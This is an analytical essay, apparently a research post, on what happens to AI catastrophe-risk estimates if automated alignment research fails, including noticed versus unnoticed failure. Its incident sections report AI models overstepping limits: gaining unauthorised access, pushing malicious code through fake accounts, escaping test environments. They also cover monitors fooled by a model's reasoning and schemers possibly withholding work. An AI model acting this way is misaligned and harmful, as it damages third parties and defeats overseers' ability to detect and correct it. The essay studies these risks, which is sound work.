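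Much alignment research is normal science by this standard. For example, researchers have trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Experimenters have better access to an AI model than biologists have to a living brain, and they can run tests at computer speed. Other alignment work is conceptual, including theories of what makes something an agent, descriptions of how AI might cause harm, and overall safety arguments. Carlsmith thinks humans have a good record of judging normal science but a weak one of judging conceptual work, so his version of the plan starts with experiments.

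He suggests several ways to use that research to improve checking. Developers could keep recent results in string theory, a highly technical branch of physics, out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether a debate between two AI systems helps those people spot the mistakes. They could also build a simulated society, have AI systems predict its future, and run the simulation to see which predictions were right.

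Another line of research would test how well good behaviour carries over to harder problems. Suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not of difficulty 3. They could train a model on difficulty 1 and measure how well it does on difficulty 2, as evidence of how well it would do on difficulty 3. Research on models' internals might also help. If people could see that a model was doing its best, they would have some reason to trust work they couldn't judge directly.

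Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem of evaluation. But a developer that relies on a flawed safety argument may not get a second attempt, as it would if a plan for a more capable model failed.

Many of Carlsmith's proposals are practical, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests. They suggest using tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, and research completed after a model's training data ends. Their main objection is that a model's results on difficulty 2 are evidence about difficulty 3, the problems nobody can judge, only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. People can't confirm that without judging difficulty 3. Carlsmith himself doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated each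 one. Human experts might be in the same position with superhuman research.

Splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if people are better at the smaller ones. Some will remain difficult, such as judging how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a real one. The smaller answers in a safety assessment are also probabilities that depend on one another, so people need to know how they are related before combining them. Existing methods assume that the answers combine simply, like the steps of a logical proof.

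Carlsmith concedes part of this. He writes that any adequate safety argument for an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, because someone must fit many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building the MVP won't need major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If he is right, humans might do the conceptual part themselves. But automated experiments would also give them far more evidence to combine, so their work would grow just when the developer wanted to move quickly.

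Starting with experiments therefore seems like a good way to improve current methods, but it gives less reason to believe that the final safety assessment will be right. A forecaster whose low estimate depends on this plan needs to expect that methods for checking conceptual work will improve before anyone has to rely on them.

### Audits that gave no warning

Anthropic has since reported a case in which its tests missed serious misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed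 it.

Anthropic audits its models for misalignment before releasing them. It wrote that these audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, which it describes as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. But it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests, and says that building evaluations that reliably find every failure before deployment is still an unsolved problem.

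People also misread the evidence after the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, it decided it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

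Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the rest of the record, it flagged about half. The monitor had accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real. In this case it was a poor check on the model because it made the same mistake.

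Using an AI agent also left a gap in Anthropic's investigation. The first search, of about 141,000 records, relied on the agent and missed a set of records that included the fourth incident. Staff found these records in August while preparing material for METR. A second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The test results had pointed in the right direction, but the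 difference was too small to change the decision.

This supports the claim that people can misjudge the evidence about a model without noticing. It is weaker evidence that automated research would do worse than human research, since people designed the audits and made the release decision. It is also some evidence that trial and error can help, since Anthropic found the problem, changed its interpretation within six weeks and measured lower rates of the behaviour in newer models. Anthropic could do this because the errors were survivable. The models stuck to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals.

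It is also hard to judge whether the newer models are really better. In 150 runs of a simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was a simulation, so the runs don't show what they would do with real systems.

In a separate incident, the AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access while testing Mythos 5 on a security challenge. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. The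 two organisations openly disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell that they were being tested. If training was the reason, the next model is probably safer, but if the models recognised the test, the improved results are little evidence of how the next one will behave in use.

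## How the estimates would move if automation underdelivered

Anthropic discovered that its audits had missed serious misalignment when its models broke into real computer systems, and it then changed its tests. Automated alignment research could fail just as visibly, and developers would then know they had no method for aligning the next model. It could also fail without anyone noticing, in which case nobody would change anything. A single figure for the risk after failure, such as the 40% in the first example, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

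### How the research could fall short

Automated alignment research underdelivers if it produces nothing adequate and people know it, if its results come too late, if it solves only the problems people can measure, or if it contains errors nobody notices.

A failure that people know about is probably the least dangerous outcome. The developer would still have its current model and no false evidence that the next one is safe. It would probably delay the next model, monitor its existing systems more closely and try other lines of research.

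How much the developer should worry depends on why the research failed. Carlsmith suggests that the developer may have too few experts and examples of good research to train its AI systems well, because alignment is a young field, or that it may have skipped the tedious work that automating any job requires. Time and money can fix both problems. But he also considers the possibility that no amount of research at the level of top human experts, automated or not, would be enough. People would then have to either give up on superintelligence or find a way to make human researchers much more capable.

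Even when people notice that automated alignment research has failed, the failure can be more dangerous than it looks, because a scheming system could be withholding good work. People would then blame the difficulty of the problem and might keep giving the system access to their code and computers.

If the research is late, the developer will have a promising method that isn't ready in time for the next model. It would probably use the method before it is fully tested and rely on monitoring to cover the remaining risk, especially if a rival were close behind. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to do a great deal of alignment research frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion, even with AI systems that are good at the research.

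Extra time helps most in this case, and the AI Futures Project has modelled how much time company rules could add. Lifland reports that if developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to build its successors, they would fully automate AI research about two months later, and AI would automate nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it applied throughout the takeoff. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Such rules could save a plan that was running a month or two late, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

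In the 2026 experiments, agents did well on scored problems and badly on open questions, so it is quite likely that AI systems will solve only the measurable problems. The developer would then have a model with excellent scores on every known fault. Those scores would be weak evidence about scheming, but a developer in a hurry might treat them as proof that the model was safe.

Better scores could mislead even a careful developer. In an example from *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a developer wants agents that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. The developer can't grade that skill, so it trains the agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hopes they will learn what drives a model's behaviour. But if those tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agents may learn only how models behave in them.

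Solving only the measurable problems would still be valuable. That research could improve how people check the rest, as Carlsmith proposes, and help them contain AI systems they don't trust. The risk after this partial success depends on whether people remember what the experiments left out.

When errors in the research go unnoticed, the developer sees no reason to pause, warn governments or look for another approach. It deploys the misaligned model, gives it more freedom as trust grows, and has it help assess its successor. The research may be no worse than in a noticed failure, and could even be better, but the risk is higher because people act on its results.

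### Splitting the risk after failure

The numbers here are illustrative. In the first example, automation had a 70% chance of working, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it worked and 40% if it failed. Suppose the 30% chance of failure is made up of a 20% chance of a noticed failure, after which the risk is 25%, and a 10% chance of an unnoticed one, after which it is 70%. Late results and partial solutions count as noticed if people know what is missing. The total is unchanged:

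R = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.155

Unnoticed failures happen in only one case in ten but account for nearly half of the total risk. The 25% risk after a noticed failure is lower than the 30% risk without automation, assuming a visible failure would persuade at least some people to slow down.

| Case | Chance it works | Chance of noticed failure | Chance of unnoticed failure | Total risk | Risk when developers believe it worked |
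|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 15.5% | 13% |
| Noticed and unnoticed chances swapped | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% | 19% |
| Automation less likely to work | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 24% | 24% |

The total risk is most sensitive to the chance of an unnoticed failure. Moving ten percentage points of probability from success to unnoticed failure adds 6.5 points to the risk, whereas moving the same amount to noticed failure adds only two. The higher chance of unnoticed failure accounts for more than three quarters of the 8.5-point rise in the total between the first row and the last.

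The risk after success also matters, because it applies in most cases. Raising it from 5% to 15% would add seven percentage points to the total. But the 5% figure already assumes correct methods, and the most obvious reason to raise it, errors that nobody has found, belongs under unnoticed failure. Changing the risk after failure has a smaller effect. Ten more points of risk after an unnoticed failure would add one point to the total, and ten more after a noticed failure would add two.

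The last column shows how much the apparent success of automated research should reassure a forecaster. Developers believe the research has worked both when it has and when it contains errors they haven't noticed. Apparent success should lower the forecaster's estimate from 15.5% to 13% in the first example, but barely lower it in the last row.

If unnoticed failure is likely enough, trying to automate alignment research does more harm than good. Suppose the chance of a noticed failure stays at 20%, and any drop in the chance of success goes entirely to unnoticed failure. The total risk then passes the 30% risk without automation once the chance of an unnoticed failure reaches about one in three. This comparison holds only if the forecaster's view of how hard alignment is stays the same. Someone who expects more failures because the problem looks harder should also raise their estimates of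 the risk without automation and the risk after each kind of failure.

### What developers could fall back on

The 25% risk after a noticed failure depends on what else people could try. The simplest option is a longer pause, since human researchers could keep working while capabilities stood still. The value of a pause depends on how quickly they make progress. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each year of research removes about one percentage point of risk. At that rate, a two-month pause would remove about a sixth of a point, and a ten-year pause would remove about ten points.

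Enhancing human researchers, which for Carlsmith includes brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces and other biological interventions, could make them faster or more capable. Enhanced people might keep human values by default, which would avoid the problem of giving such values to a machine. But researchers with biological brains would still be slow and scarce, and the technology would take a long time to develop. Emulated researchers could work at machine speed, though Carlsmith expects that most versions of enhancement would also need a significant slowdown.

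A developer could also keep using AI systems it believes to be scheming. Carlsmith says this should scare us, and that anyone who seems headed for it should first look for a different plan. Developers who tried it would need to check the work very strictly, stop the systems from withholding their best research, and block any attempt to escape or to manipulate people. He would make it temporary, to produce enough research to rule out scheming afterwards. He is more hopeful about using such systems for experiments than for conceptual questions.

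Greenblatt and Larsen consider a more drastic option, in which the leading developer stops improving its models, lets a rival overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety research to offer to whichever developer is ahead. This would also send governments a costly signal that the danger was real. But the rival might not use the research properly, and Greenblatt and Larsen think a company's leaders would be quite unlikely to accept the plan.

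Finally, alignment may turn out to be easy. This is the only fallback that doesn't require anyone to make a decision, and it would protect people even after an unnoticed failure. But a forecaster can count on it less after a failure. In the earlier example, where alignment was equally likely to be easy or hard, the chance that it was easy fell to one in four once automation had failed.

Fallbacks make the total less sensitive to any one condition. If each of the five conditions for automation to work has a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, all five hold with probability 59%. Lowering one of them to 60% cuts this to 39%, a loss of 20 percentage points. If there are also two fallbacks, each with a 30% chance of averting a catastrophe and independent of each other and of automation, the chance that at least one of the three routes works is 80%. Lowering the same condition to 60%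 then cuts this to 70%. The loss is about half as large because automation affects the outcome only when both fallbacks fail, which has a 49% chance of happening.

The fallbacks are probably not independent, because several of them need the same pause. Suppose both fallbacks in this example work if there is a long pause and fail otherwise, and that the chance of a long pause is 30%. The chance that some route works is then 71%, and bad news about automation cuts it to 58%. The second fallback doesn't raise either figure, because it works only when the first one does.

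In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky prefers to think of a playbook rather than a plan. He thinks a plan suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult goals, and he doesn't believe that failure is nearly certain by default. On that view, automated alignment research is one of several things that can improve the odds, and if it failed, the risk would rise but a catastrophe would not be certain.

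All these fallbacks, except alignment being easy, depend on people knowing that the research has failed. A forecaster who sees many good fallbacks can therefore reasonably estimate a low risk if people notice the failure, but has much less reason to if they don't.

### Whether a noticed failure would lead to a halt

A noticed failure is less dangerous only if developers respond to it. Suppose the 25% risk in the example is an average of two equally likely cases. Developers either halt for as long as they need to, which leaves a risk of 10%, or carry on, which leaves a risk of 40%. The total risk would fall from 15.5% to 12.5% if they were certain to halt, and rise to 18.5% if they were certain to carry on.

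Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a commitment to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says that Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe.

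Version 3 of the policy dropped the commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The same argument would apply after a leader noticed a failure. If it had found no way to align its next model, it could reason that a rival would soon build something just as dangerous with fewer precautions. This reasoning is weaker if the leader is well ahead or the rival is also willing to stop, but the leader would have to believe one of these things while under great pressure.

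Dropping the pledge may also have made a joint halt harder to arrange. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thinks people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them damaged trust among AI companies and between companies and governments. Karnofsky, who advocated the change, had in 2023 counted safety standards with outside monitoring among his reasons for optimism. According to Zvi, he now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

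By the summer, both leading companies were describing a slowdown as something for the world or governments to arrange. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work after the security incidents that began to come to light in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it does to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

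Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) lists these measures and similar ones at OpenAI, but says neither company "is stopping."

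OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that training restarted on 1 October, so the pause lasted less than a month. METR and Redwood Research later said they had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

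In each of these cases, the company had a specific fault to fix, and it restarted training once it was satisfied with the repair. If a company failed to find an alignment method, nobody would know what the repair was or how long it would take. The pauses show that companies will give up a few weeks of progress to deal with a known problem, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would wait for years.

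OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the case that matters. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore acted on evidence of misalignment before the public had the model. But withholding one model is easier when a company has others to sell, and it does not necessarily halt development, since the developer can still use the model internally or train a successor.

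The best evidence that a company might halt is Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted at least six more weeks to improve alignment and security against theft of the model. The delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to other projects, including alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

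Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had been listed for less than two weeks, so one rise in its share price is only weak evidence against the idea that a public company can't afford to slow down at all. Investors could respond very differently to a delay of years.

The delay was also short compared with what a serious failure would require. Lifland writes that postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the company makes up most of the lost time once training starts.

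Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But a company could fail to find a safe way to build its next model and still believe that one exists, so the promise might never take effect. Only Anthropic would decide whether the condition for stopping had been met. The old policy at least named a threshold in advance, although Anthropic was free to change it and did.

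Laws could make a halt depend less on a company's own judgement. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model's release, internal use or further training if it presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is immature. The company would still have to report any failure it noticed, or a regulator would have to find it independently.

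Based on this record, a short pause after a noticed failure seems likely, but a long one by a single company does not. If a forecaster gave developers only a 20% chance of halting for long enough, they would put the risk after a noticed failure at 34%, and the total in the example would rise from 15.5% to about 17%. Swapping the chances of noticed and unnoticed failure would raise the total more.

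### Whether forecasters have already allowed for this

A careful forecaster's estimate may already account for underdelivery. The 15.5% estimate in the first example includes a 30% chance that automated research fails. The forecaster should raise it only if they learn that failure is more likely or more dangerous than they had assumed, not merely that it is possible.

In the first example, there is a 20% chance that developers will notice a failure, which would raise the estimate to 25%, and an 80% chance that the research will appear to have worked, which would lower it to about 13%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 15.5%, the same as the original estimate. A forecaster who expected future news to raise the estimate on average should raise it now.

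A forecaster who correctly accounts for the chance of failure can still be misled later. In one of every eight cases where the research appears to have worked, it contains serious errors that nobody has noticed. The forecaster would lower the estimate in those cases too, even though the risk would be 70%.

It is also hard to tell which failures each estimate already accounts for. Carlsmith says that failure "seems unfortunately plausible", but he gave his best-known figure years before he wrote that. None of the ten forecasters or groups sorted earlier gives separate figures for noticed and unnoticed failures.

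Some of the relevant evidence is also newer than their 2023 estimates. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, and its audits missed the misalignment behind the 2026 incidents. Both are reasons to raise an estimate that relied on developers noticing a failure and stopping. But OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed training a total of four times between the summer and the end of November, once without an incident to prompt it. That is a reason to lower the estimate, though the delays were short.

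Forecasters who considered only visible failures are the most likely to have underestimated the risk from automation falling short. If every failure in the first example were noticed, and the risk after each were 25%, the total risk would be 11%. If one failure in three went unnoticed, the total would rise to 15.5%, even though automated research would be just as likely to work.
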